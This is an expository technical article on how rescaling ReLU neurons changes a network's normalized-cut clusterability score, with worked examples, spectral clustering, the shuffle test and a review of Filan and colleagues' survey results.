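# How rescaling ReLU neurons changes the clusterability score of a neural network, and how the score can be normalized

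## ReLU networks as weighted graphs, and how clusterability is scored

A neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a simple function of that sum, and training adjusts the weights. A network is *clusterable* to the extent that its neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. To score clusterability, researchers treat the network as a graph and apply the normalized cut, a measure from graph theory. The score depends on the weights, but many networks' weights can be changed without changing the function they compute.

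Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want such a score because they could study a modular network one module at a time and then combine what they learned, as Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) argue in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) propose the more modest use of screening a large network for sets of neurons that deserve a closer look.

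### ReLU networks and rescaling

In a feed-forward network the neurons sit in layers and signals travel in one direction. The input layer holds the data (the pixels of an image, say), the output layer holds the answer, and the layers between them are hidden. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, set out the fully connected case, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Write $w_{ij}$ for the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, $b_j$ for the bias of neuron $j$ (a constant added to its sum), and $a_i$ for the number neuron $i$ puts out. A hidden neuron then computes

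$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Output neurons take the same kind of weighted sum but skip the ReLU.

The ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any $c > 0$. Since $cz$ has the same sign as $z$, both sides equal $cz$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Now take a single hidden neuron with incoming weights $u$, bias $b$ and an outgoing weight $v$. Its contribution to the next layer is $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x + b)$. Multiply the incoming weights and the bias by $c$, and divide the outgoing weight by $c$:

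$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,u \cdot x + c\,b) = \frac{v}{c}\,c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x + b) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x + b).$$

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ changes nothing downstream. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) give the version without a bias in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. The bias has to scale with the incoming weights, because otherwise the neuron would switch on at different inputs. To check that the output is unchanged, suppose a neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3. On the input (1, 1), its sum is 2 and its contribution is 6. With $c = 10$, the incoming weights become 20 and −10, the bias becomes 10 and the outgoing weight becomes 0.3. The sum is then 20, and the contribution is still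 6.

Every hidden neuron can have its own factor. Choose a positive $c_j$ for each neuron, with $c = 1$ at the inputs and outputs. The general rule, which Bona-Pellissier and colleagues state in an equivalent form, is

$$w_{ij} \mapsto \frac{c_j}{c_i}\,w_{ij}, \qquad b_j \mapsto c_j\,b_j.$$

This is easy to verify one layer at a time. Suppose every neuron $i$ in some layer now outputs $c_i$ times its old value, which is trivially true of the inputs with $c_i = 1$. Neuron $j$ in the next layer multiplies each of those outputs by $(c_j/c_i)\,w_{ij}$, so the $c_i$ cancels and its sum, including the bias, is $c_j$ times the old one. By positive homogeneity, its output is also $c_j$ times the old output. The argument repeats up to the output layer, where the factor is 1, so the network's output is unchanged. Networks that can be turned into each other this way are *rescaling-equivalent*. A network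 with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the size Filan and colleagues use in most of their experiments on fully connected networks, has a great many equivalents because its 1,024 factors can be set freely.

The identity fails when $c$ is negative. For example, with $c = -1$ and $z = 2$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2)$ is 0 while $-\mathrm{ReLU}(2)$ is −2. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the invertible linear maps that can pass through a layer of ReLUs are the permutations of neurons combined with positive rescalings. The same holds for the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope in place of the flat part. Permutations don't change the clusterability score, since they only relabel the vertices of the graph.

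Smooth activation functions mostly lack this rescaling symmetry. The GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. GELU(2) is about 1.95, but twice GELU(1) is about 1.68, so doubling the input does not double the output. For tanh, the only exact symmetry of this kind is a sign flip. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026), a paper on machine-learning models that take other networks' weights as input, accordingly counts continuous rescalings as a symmetry only of "suitable architectures".

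### The weight graph

Filan and colleagues turn a fully connected network into an undirected weighted graph. Each neuron becomes a vertex, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. A network with 28-by-28-pixel inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten output classes becomes a graph with 1,818 vertices and just under 400,000 edges.

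The graph leaves out the network's biases. It also ignores the signs of the weights, so a strongly inhibiting connection counts the same as a strongly exciting one. Filan and colleagues also leave out any neuron whose connections have all been removed by pruning (the deletion of small weights during training).

In a convolutional network, the same small filter slides over the whole image, so each neuron is one of many copies. Filan and colleagues therefore use channels as vertices, where a channel is the full map that one filter produces. The connection between two channels is a small two-dimensional grid of numbers, and the edge weight is the sum of the absolute values of those numbers (the $L_1$ norm). They also tried the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and found similar results. The graph leaves out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end. Many convolutional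 networks also have batch normalization between layers, which divides each channel by a running estimate of its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor. Filan and colleagues apply both scalings to the edge weights, so that the graph reflects the connection strengths the network uses.

### The normalized cut

The *degree* of a neuron is the total weight of the edges that touch it. The *volume* of a group of neurons, $\mathrm{vol}(X)$, is the sum of their degrees, so an edge with both ends inside the group counts twice. Write $W(X, \bar X)$ for the total weight of the edges that run from the group $X$ to the rest of the network. For a division of all the neurons into $k$ groups, the *normalized cut*, or n-cut, is

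$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_l, \bar X_l)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_l)}.$$

Low values mean high clusterability. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the whole lies between 0 and $k$.

Suppose a toy network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, divided into two lanes with one neuron from each layer. Weights within a lane have absolute value 4, and weights between lanes have absolute value 1. In each lane, the input has degree 5, the hidden neuron 10 and the output 5, for a volume of 20. Four edges of weight 1 connect the lanes, so the n-cut of this division is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. If all the weights were equal, the same division would have an n-cut of 1.

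Dividing by the volume discourages partitions that isolate a single neuron. Gallier (2013) explains in *Notes on Elementary Spectral Graph Theory* that minimizing only the weight of the cut edges often separates one vertex from all the others. A group with one neuron has no internal edges, so its cut weight equals its volume and its term is 1, the worst possible value.

Filan and colleagues, like Gallier, use the formula above, whereas Hod and colleagues multiply it by ½, so their scores have to be doubled before they are compared with Filan's. Filan and colleagues also use 12 groups, while Hod and colleagues use 16 or 32. Since the maximum of the n-cut grows with the number of groups $k$, scores for different $k$ are not comparable either.

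### Finding the groups

The formula scores a division that someone already has. To score a network one needs the best division, and finding it is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search on a graph of this size. Filan and colleagues use a standard approximation, the normalized spectral clustering of Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik, in the form that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, gives it:

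1. Put the edge weights in a matrix $A$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and form the graph Laplacian $L = D - A$.
2. Find the first $k$ eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian $D^{-1}L$, where "first" means those with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron.
3. Give every neuron the $k$ numbers that the $k$ eigenvectors assign to it, and treat them as its coordinates in a $k$-dimensional space.
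4. Run k-means on these points. This algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.

The n-cut of the groups that come out is the network's score.

The Laplacian earns its place through an identity. If $f$ assigns a number $f_i$ to each neuron, then

$$f^{\top} L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2,$$

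which is small exactly when strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. For two groups the link to the n-cut is exact. Gallier shows that if $f$ takes one value on the first group and another on the second, and the two values balance when weighted by volume, then the n-cut equals $f^{\top}Lf / f^{\top}Df$. The hard part of the problem is the demand that $f$ take only two values. Drop that demand, and what remains is an eigenvector problem that ordinary linear algebra solves quickly. K-means then turns the continuous answer back into groups.

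In the toy network, the first eigenvector is constant and carries no information. The second is +1 on one lane and −1 on the other, and its eigenvalue is 0.4, the n-cut of the division into lanes. Real networks are less regular, but a limiting case shows how the method works. Von Luxburg proves that a graph made of $k$ entirely separate pieces has exactly $k$ eigenvalues equal to 0, with eigenvectors that are constant on each piece. All the neurons in a piece then map to a single point, so k-means can trivially separate the pieces.

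Because the method is approximate, the score can be higher than the lowest n-cut the network allows, but never lower. K-means starts from random centres, which can affect its result. Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable on large image classifiers, and used 100 random starts for those instead of 10. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) applies the same Laplacian and k-means to single layers, after scaling each neuron's incoming weights to unit norm.

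### What a given n-cut means

Filan and colleagues interpret n-cut$/k$ as a probability. Suppose we cut every edge in the middle, leaving a stub attached to the neuron at each end, and give each stub the weight of the whole edge. We then pick one of the $k$ groups uniformly at random, and pick one of the stubs attached to that group's neurons with probability proportional to its weight. For group $X_l$, the probability that the stub's edge leaves the group is $W(X_l, \bar X_l)/\mathrm{vol}(X_l)$, and averaging over the groups gives n-cut$/k$.

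In the toy network, the draw fails one time in five. Before training, Filan's fully connected networks have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 for $k = 12$, which is a failure probability of about 0.86. If edges ran between 12 groups of equal volume regardless of the grouping, the draw would fail about 11 times in 12, a probability of 0.92. The draw picks each group with equal probability whatever its size, so a group of a few neurons affects the score as much as a group of several hundred.

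*Unsupervised spectral learning* (2012) explains the same idea using a random walk on the graph, which at each step follows an edge with probability proportional to its weight. Each term of the n-cut is the probability that a walk currently in the corresponding group leaves it at the next step.

### The shuffle test

A low n-cut by itself is weak evidence of structure. If a layer has a few large weights and many near zero, some division of the neurons will avoid cutting the large weights, wherever they are. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish *absolute* clusterability, which is how low the n-cut is, from *relative* clusterability, which is how low it is compared with the n-cuts of networks that have the same weights randomly rearranged.

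To measure the second, they randomly permute the entries within each weight matrix of the trained network. They do this 50 times, and for each shuffled copy they build the graph, run the clustering and compute the n-cut. (For convolutional networks, they build the graph first and then shuffle the edge weights between channels.) A shuffled copy keeps each layer's distribution of weights, including its share of zeros, but loses all information about which neurons the weights connect. In a stricter variant, they shuffle only the nonzero entries, which also preserves the pattern of surviving connections.

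The p-value comes from the network's rank among its shuffles. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* describes the general recipe, which for a score where low is good becomes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with an n-cut at or below the network's}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}.$$

If the arrangement of weights were no better than random, the network's n-cut would be equally likely to take any rank among the 51 values. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles therefore gets $p = 1/51$, just under 0.02, which is what "p < 0.02" means in Filan's tables. This is the smallest p-value that 50 shuffles can give, however large the gap. Filan and colleagues also report a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the mean of the shuffled ones, which distinguishes a small gap from a large one.

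Other scores include the comparison with chance in their formula. The best known is modularity, which is the edge weight inside each group minus the weight expected from the neurons' degrees alone. Modularity has its own problems on layered networks, where *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that Louvain, a common algorithm for finding groups with high modularity, produces groups that span too few layers.

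Shuffling a layer's weights also removes differences in scale between neurons, which matters when neurons are rescaled. If one neuron's incoming weights are all large and its neighbour's are all small, the shuffle spreads large and small weights over both, so the shuffled copies lose a difference in scale that the network under test still has.

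## How rescaling changes the score of an unchanged network

The n-cut does not depend on the overall size of the weights. Multiplying every edge by the same positive number multiplies each group's cut weight and volume by that number, so the ratio of the two stays the same. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Filan and colleagues, notes that a change in n-cut during training can't come from all the weights growing or shrinking by the same factor.

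Rescaling hidden neurons changes the relative sizes of edges. The factors $c_j/c_i$ multiply to 1 along any path from an input to an output, so some edges can grow only if others shrink. The n-cut depends on these relative sizes, so it generally changes even though the network still computes the same function. This is undesirable, as is the fact that doubling every weight changes the function but leaves the n-cut the same.

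### A network with two hidden neurons

As an example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, and two outputs. All its weights are 1 and it has no biases. Both hidden neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and each output is $h_1 + h_2$.

Rescaling $h_1$ by $c$ and $h_2$ by $1/c$ changes the weights into $h_1$ and out of $h_2$ to $c$, and the other four weights to $1/c$. The outputs stay the same.

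Consider the division into {inputs, $h_1$} and {$h_2$, outputs}. Four edges cross it: two from the inputs to $h_2$ and two from $h_1$ to the outputs. Each has weight $1/c$, for a cut weight of $4/c$. In the first group, each input has degree $c + 1/c$ and $h_1$ has degree $2c + 2/c$, so the volume is $4c + 4/c$. The second group has the same volume by symmetry. The n-cut is therefore

$$2 \cdot \frac{4/c}{4c + 4/c} = \frac{2}{c^2 + 1}.$$

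| $c$ | Weights inside the groups | Weights between the groups | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

For $c \geq 1$, no other division into two groups scores lower, because the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian is also $2/(c^2+1)$, and a two-group n-cut can't be below that eigenvalue.

At $c = 2$ the score is 0.4, the same as for the earlier toy network with two lanes, even though the rescaled network has no lanes. Its two hidden neurons do the same job, but the clustering groups one with the inputs and the other with the outputs. Every path from input to output crosses between the groups along a "weak" edge, so the whole output depends on these edges. Their weights are small only because the network amplifies the signal just before or after them.

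### How far the score can fall

The same trick works on any network with one hidden layer, as long as two of its hidden neurons have nonzero weights on both sides. Let $a$ be the total absolute weight coming into $h_1$, let $b$ be the total going out of $h_2$, and let $K$ be the total of all the other edges. Put the inputs and $h_1$ in one group and the outputs and $h_2$ in the other, and place the remaining hidden neurons anywhere. Rescale $h_1$ and $h_2$ as before, with $c \geq 1$. The edges into $h_1$ and out of $h_2$ lie inside the groups and grow with $c$, so the volumes are at least $2ac$ and $2bc$. No other edge grows, so the cut weight is at most $K$. Hence

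$$\text{n-cut} \leq \frac{K}{2c}\left(\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}\right),$$

which approaches 0 as $c$ increases. One hidden neuron would not be enough. If a network has only one, all its edges meet there, so in any division into two groups one group has no internal edges and contributes a term of 1.

With two or more hidden layers it is enough to apply a single factor to the whole first hidden layer. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the total absolute weights of the first two weight matrices, and let $R$ be the total of all the later ones. Multiplying the first matrix by $c$ and dividing the second by $c$ gives the division between the first and second hidden layers an n-cut of

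$$\frac{S_2}{2c^2 S_1 + S_2} + \frac{S_2}{S_2 + 2cR}.$$

If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $R$ are equal, this is 0.67 at $c = 1$, 0.053 at $c = 10$ and 0.005 at $c = 100$.

These arguments are for two groups and do not show that rescaling can drive the 12-group score of Filan and colleagues to 0. They are hard to extend because a neuron's factor scales all its incoming weights equally, so it can't strengthen the neuron's tie to one input while weakening its tie to another.

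If a network has four hidden layers and all its weights are equal, rescaling can't lower its 12-group n-cut below 7. After any rescaling, the entry of a weight matrix for neurons $i$ and $j$ is $c_j/c_i$, so the matrix has rank 1. Each rank-1 matrix adds at most one eigenvalue below 1 to the normalized Laplacian, so the network's five weight matrices add at most five. The n-cut of $k$ groups is never less than the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, which for $k = 12$ is at least 12 − 5 = 7.

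Rescaling can get close to that floor if half the neurons in each hidden layer get a large factor and the other half a small one. The small-factor half of each layer then has strong connections to the large-factor half of the next. The inputs join the large-factor half of the first hidden layer, and the outputs join the small-factor half of the last. This makes five nearly isolated groups. Seven single neurons, such as input pixels, bring the number of groups to twelve, and each adds 1 to the score. The total is just over 7, compared with 10.2 to 10.4 for Filan's untrained networks. Trained weight matrices usually have higher rank, so the floor of 7 does not apply to them, and how far rescaling would move their 12-group scores can only be found by measuring.

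Some trained networks have 12-group scores near 0 without being rescaled. Filan and colleagues occasionally found such scores after training with $L_2$ regularization, a penalty on squared weights. They attributed these scores to small groups of neurons that were effectively disconnected from the rest of the network, and retrained those networks.

### Why the shuffle test does not repair this

In the example with two hidden neurons, rescaling also changes relative clusterability, even though the shuffled copies contain the same rescaled weights as the network. Each layer has four weights, two equal to $c$ and two equal to $1/c$. There are six ways to choose which two are large in each layer, so there are 36 shuffle patterns in all.

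At $c = 1$ every weight is the same, so all 36 patterns score the same as the network and $p = 1$. At $c = 10$ only six patterns score at or below the network's 0.02:

- the network's own pattern, and the one that swaps the roles of $h_1$ and $h_2$;
- four patterns in which the large weights form two separate lanes from input to output.

The next-best patterns score 0.026. The share of patterns that score at or below the network drops from 36 out of 36 to 6 out of 36, and the same six remain for any $c$ above 1.

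A share of one in six is not significant, but only because the network is so small. If the network has six inputs and six outputs, and its two hidden neurons are rescaled in the same way with $c = 10$, the n-cut is still 0.02. Each layer now has 12 weights, six of them large, so the large and small weights can be arranged in 924 ways per layer. Of the 924 × 924 combinations, only 924 tie with the network and none scores lower, so a random shuffle matches its score one time in 924. In about 95% of tests, all 50 shuffles would score higher than the network, giving $p = 1/51$. A network that computes the same function with all weights equal gets $p = 1$.

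The test fails because shuffling usually spreads the large weights over both hidden neurons. This removes the difference in scale between the neurons, and the test counts that change as a loss of structure.

Rescaling can also hide real structure. Suppose a network with two hidden layers has two real lanes with weak connections between them, and scores lower than all its shuffles. If its whole first hidden layer is rescaled by a large enough factor, the best division into two groups separates the early layers from the late ones instead of following the lanes. The score of that division depends only on the total weight of each layer, which shuffling within layers preserves. Every shuffled copy can therefore score at least as low as the network, and $p$ rises to 1.

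A division by depth may explain one of Filan's results. When Filan and colleagues repeated their tests on pruned networks with two groups instead of 12, the average n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33 for both the trained networks and their shuffles. None of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles, although most did with 4, 7 or 10 groups. Dividing by depth would give trained and shuffled networks nearly identical scores. Filan and colleagues do not give this explanation, and conclude only that their results hold when the number of groups is not too small.

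### What happens when an optimizer minimizes the score

Someone who only measures trained networks might never encounter an extreme rescaling, but the risk is greater when low n-cut is a training objective, as in one of Filan's experiments. The n-cut is hard to train on directly because it depends on a discrete assignment of neurons to groups, so Filan and colleagues instead penalize the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. Small eigenvalues mean that the graph is easy to divide, and an eigenvalue that differs from all the others has a gradient with respect to the weights.

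Filan and colleagues argue that such a penalty will lead to rescaling. Extra weights near 0 make it easier to cut light edges while keeping heavy ones, and rescaling creates such weights without making the network "any more modular in any real sense". They therefore reset the norm of each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every gradient step.

The example shows how strong the incentive to rescale is. The network's second eigenvalue is $2/(c^2+1)$ for $c \geq 1$, and when $c$ is below 1 the two hidden neurons swap roles. The eigenvalue is therefore highest in the original network, where $c = 1$, and it keeps falling as $c$ moves further from 1 in either direction.

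The task loss, which measures the network's errors, does not prevent this. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) describes the geometry for networks with one hidden layer. All rescaling-equivalent versions of a network have the same task loss, and a function's gradient is perpendicular to any surface on which the function is constant, so the task gradient has no component in the direction of a rescaling. If training follows the task gradient in very small steps, the difference between the squared norms of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays constant. The gradient of a penalty on eigenvalues does have a component in the rescaling direction, and the task gradient does not counteract it.

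Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, would limit this drift. In the example, the sum of squared weights is $4(c^2 + 1/c^2)$, which rises from 8 at $c = 1$ to about 400 at $c = 10$. How far the network drifts would depend on the relative strengths of the two penalties, which are unrelated to modularity.

### The same symmetry and flat minima

Researchers who study generalization, meaning how well a network performs on new data, had already met this problem. A popular hypothesis holds that networks generalize better when training ends in a *flat* minimum, where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly, than in a *sharp* one. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used rescaling to attack the standard measures of flatness. Their basic transformation rescales a whole hidden layer by one factor $\alpha$, and it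 has a different effect on each measure:

- **Volume.** This measure is the size of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within some tolerance. Because one can rescale forever without changing the loss, the region has infinite volume at every minimum (leaving aside networks with an all-zero layer), so all minima count as equally flat.
- **Curvature.** The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Rescaling multiplies its entries for first-layer weights by $1/\alpha^2$, so for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian there is an equivalent one with a largest eigenvalue as big as one likes. In deep networks many eigenvalues can grow at once.
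- **Worst-case loss nearby.** This measure is the largest increase in loss within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Shrink the first layer until its norm is $\varepsilon$, and the neighbourhood includes a network whose first layer is all zeros. That network gives the same output for every input, so the worst-case loss is high.

Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a version of the third measure that searches only a random subspace of the weights.

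Rescaling affects flatness much as it affects clusterability, but with a difference that matters for training. For networks that fit their training data exactly under squared loss, *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. If the earlier neuron, with incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3, has the input (1, 1) with target 6 as its only training example, the incoming weights and bias contribute 27 to the sum and the outgoing weight contributes 4, for a total of 31. Rescaling by $c$ turns this into $27/c^2 + 4c^2$, which is about 400 at $c = 10$ and has a minimum of about 20.8 near $c = 1.6$. An optimizer that favored flatness would therefore settle on a finite scale for this neuron, while one that minimized the two-group n-cut would keep rescaling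 it.

Researchers who study flatness have disagreed since 2017 about how much the argument by Dinh and colleagues should matter. *Flatness After All?* (2025) attributes the problem to how researchers measure distance between weight settings, since most papers use Euclidean distance without comment. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) focuses on two measures that layer-wise rescaling does not change. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) go further in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They measure how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases, and this rate stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables near the minimum.

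*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls invariance to rescaling necessary but not sufficient, because the many invariant measures differ in how well they track generalization. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance as desirable but not required, because rescaling is only one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function.

The last point applies to clusterability too. In the example with two hidden neurons, raising the outgoing weights of $h_1$ from 1 to 1.5 and lowering those of $h_2$ from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change the outputs, because the two neurons compute the same value. But no rescaling turns the original network into the new one.

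## The case for scoring trained weights as they are

The simplest response to the rescaling problem is to keep scoring the weights that training produces. The misleading scores above came from rescaling factors chosen to mislead, which nobody would apply to a network they want to understand. Ordinary training starts every neuron in a layer at about the same scale, and rescaling them does not lower the task loss. Researchers also compare each score with the scores of untrained networks and shuffled copies, so any effect that comes only from the spread of the weights should appear in those scores too.

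Most of the evidence for this position comes from the survey by Filan and colleagues, who scored networks trained in many different ways. They describe resetting neuron norms only for their experiment with a clusterability penalty, so the survey's scores for fully connected networks appear to use the trained weights unchanged.

### What the survey found

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then for 20 more while pruning 90% of the weights. Some networks had no regularization. Others had dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each step, an $L_1$ penalty on the weights' absolute values, or an $L_2$ penalty on their squares. They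 ran each condition five times and compared each network's score for 12 groups with the scores of 50 shuffled versions of that network.

These are the averages for MNIST. The ± figures are standard deviations of the shuffled scores.

| Regularization | Pruned? | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 10.024 | 10.165 ± 0.035 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 ± 0.11 | 5 of 5 |
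| $L_1$ | No | 9.06 | 6.50 ± 0.14 | 0 of 5 |
| $L_2$ | No | 9.639 | 9.387 ± 0.066 | 1 of 5 |
| None | Yes | 8.880 | 9.183 ± 0.031 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.350 | 9.247 ± 0.039 | 5 of 5 |
| $L_1$ | Yes | 10.063 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| $L_2$ | Yes | 8.335 | 8.599 ± 0.081 | 3 of 5 |

The pruned dropout networks score about 23 standard deviations below their shuffles, so the difference is very reliable, though not huge. In the random draw described earlier, an edge leaves its group with probability 0.70 in these networks and 0.77 in the shuffles. The result is similar on Fashion-MNIST, where the pruned dropout networks score 8.110 and their shuffles score 9.131.

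The pruned $L_1$ networks are much less clusterable than their shuffles. Filan and colleagues call the effects of $L_1$ and $L_2$ regularization irregular and do not explain this result. The $L_1$ penalty may leave a few large weights concentrated on a few neurons, forming a core that is hard to divide. Shuffling would scatter those weights across the layer, where they would form small, nearly separate pieces. If this is right, the shuffles are not a neutral baseline for these networks.

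The $L_2$ results need a different caution. When small, nearly disconnected groups brought a network's n-cut close to zero, Filan and colleagues retrained the network and excluded the original run. They write in their conclusion that the penalties sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks", so a low raw score is not always credible, even when nobody has tampered with the weights. The retraining was reasonable, but it removed the runs where the score failed most obviously, and they do not report how many there were.

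It is unclear whether rescaling would have repaired those scores. It might have if the small groups only looked disconnected because some of their neurons had large incoming weights and tiny outgoing ones, but not if the groups really had almost no influence on the rest of the network.

### Other tasks and larger networks

If raw scores reflect something about what a network computes, they should depend on the task it was trained on. Filan and colleagues tested this with images that put two squeezed digits side by side. In one version, the digits belong to different classes and the label is their sum modulo 10, so a network could process the halves separately before combining them. In the other, both digits belong to the same class, which is also the label. After pruning, networks trained on sums had an n-cut of 8.460, against 9.181 for their shuffles, while those trained on matching digits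 had 8.923 against 9.036. The networks trained on sums thus had the lower n-cut and the larger gap, as one would hope. With clothing images, however, the gap was nearly the same for both tasks, and the networks trained on sums had the higher n-cut.

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a mix of MNIST and images of vertical lines. The n-cuts were between those of networks trained on either dataset alone. The researchers had expected the mix to give lower n-cuts than either dataset, because they thought different parts of the network would specialize.

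The results for convolutional networks are mixed. None of the 40 small pruned networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST scored below all its shuffles. VGG, a larger network trained on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, scored below all its shuffles in all five runs with dropout and pruning (6.341, against 7.977 for the shuffles). Without dropout or pruning, it scored 8.189, against 3.819 for the shuffles.

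Filan and colleagues also scored six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks are useful because nobody trained them with clusterability in mind. They made 100 shuffles of each network's weights.

| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 0.01 |
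| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 0.02 |

Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the networks, and its shuffles have the lowest n-cut of the shuffled networks. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its modular architecture. For the last three networks, the difference between the network and its shuffles is only about 1% of the score, but it is significant because the shuffles' scores barely vary. If a network uses batch normalization, its graph also includes that scaling, so its score doesn't depend only on the raw weights.

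The 2020 predecessor, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, used four groups and 320 shuffles, with ten fully connected networks per condition. On a harder task, CIFAR-10 shrunk to 28-by-28 grayscale images, the networks reached only about 42% accuracy. Without dropout, one of the ten networks scored below all its shuffles and five scored above all of theirs. With dropout, nine scored below all of theirs. The paper describes even its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

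### What the comparisons control for

Untrained networks provide a baseline for the starting weights, but training could still lower the score by changing the scale of neurons. In a relevant control, Filan and colleagues trained ten networks without dropout on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. Before pruning, the average score was 10.289, within the untrained range of 10.2 to 10.4. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 20 made no difference. After pruning, the networks trained for 20 epochs scored 9.336 and their shuffled versions scored 9.326.

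When trained on only 3,000 random images for more epochs, networks without dropout could memorize the labels. After pruning, these networks scored 8.746 on average, compared with 9.154 for their shuffles, and each of the ten scored below all of its own shuffles.

This is good evidence that the survey's results were not just a side effect of Adam or pruning. If Adam or pruning spread neurons' scales apart regardless of what a network learned, the networks that learned nothing should have had low scores too. But the control can't rule out that learning itself spreads the scales apart. Gradients from unlearnable labels have no consistent direction, so they may leave neurons closer to their starting scale than useful gradients would.

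Comparing a trained network with its shuffles doesn't settle this either. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron's strength can be measured by the product of its incoming and outgoing weight norms. Rescaling changes how this product is split between the two norms but not the product itself, so the split is arbitrary. Shuffling evens out both the strengths and the splits across neurons. A trained network could therefore score below its shuffles because its neurons form groups, because some neurons are stronger than others, or because their splits differ. Filan and colleagues did not report neuron norms for the survey or rescore the same networks after rescaling them, so the effect of the splits is untested.

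Filan and colleagues' stricter shuffle, which moves only the nonzero weights, partly controls for differences in scale between neurons. If a neuron's incoming weights are all small, pruning will delete many of them, leaving the neuron with fewer connections, and the stricter shuffle preserves that number. In the pruned networks they plotted, these shuffles scored lower than ordinary ones, but the trained networks scored lower still. Filan and colleagues took this to mean that pruning removes the right weights to promote clusterability. Differences in scale could produce the same pattern, and the stricter shuffle still mixes the sizes of the surviving weights.

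### Why the starting scale might persist

A theorem supports the claim that training preserves each neuron's scale. A hidden neuron's *norm gap* is the squared norm of its incoming weights minus the squared norm of its outgoing weights. The earlier result that very small steps keep this gap constant applied to networks with one hidden layer. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that the gap also stays constant in fully connected networks of any depth with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

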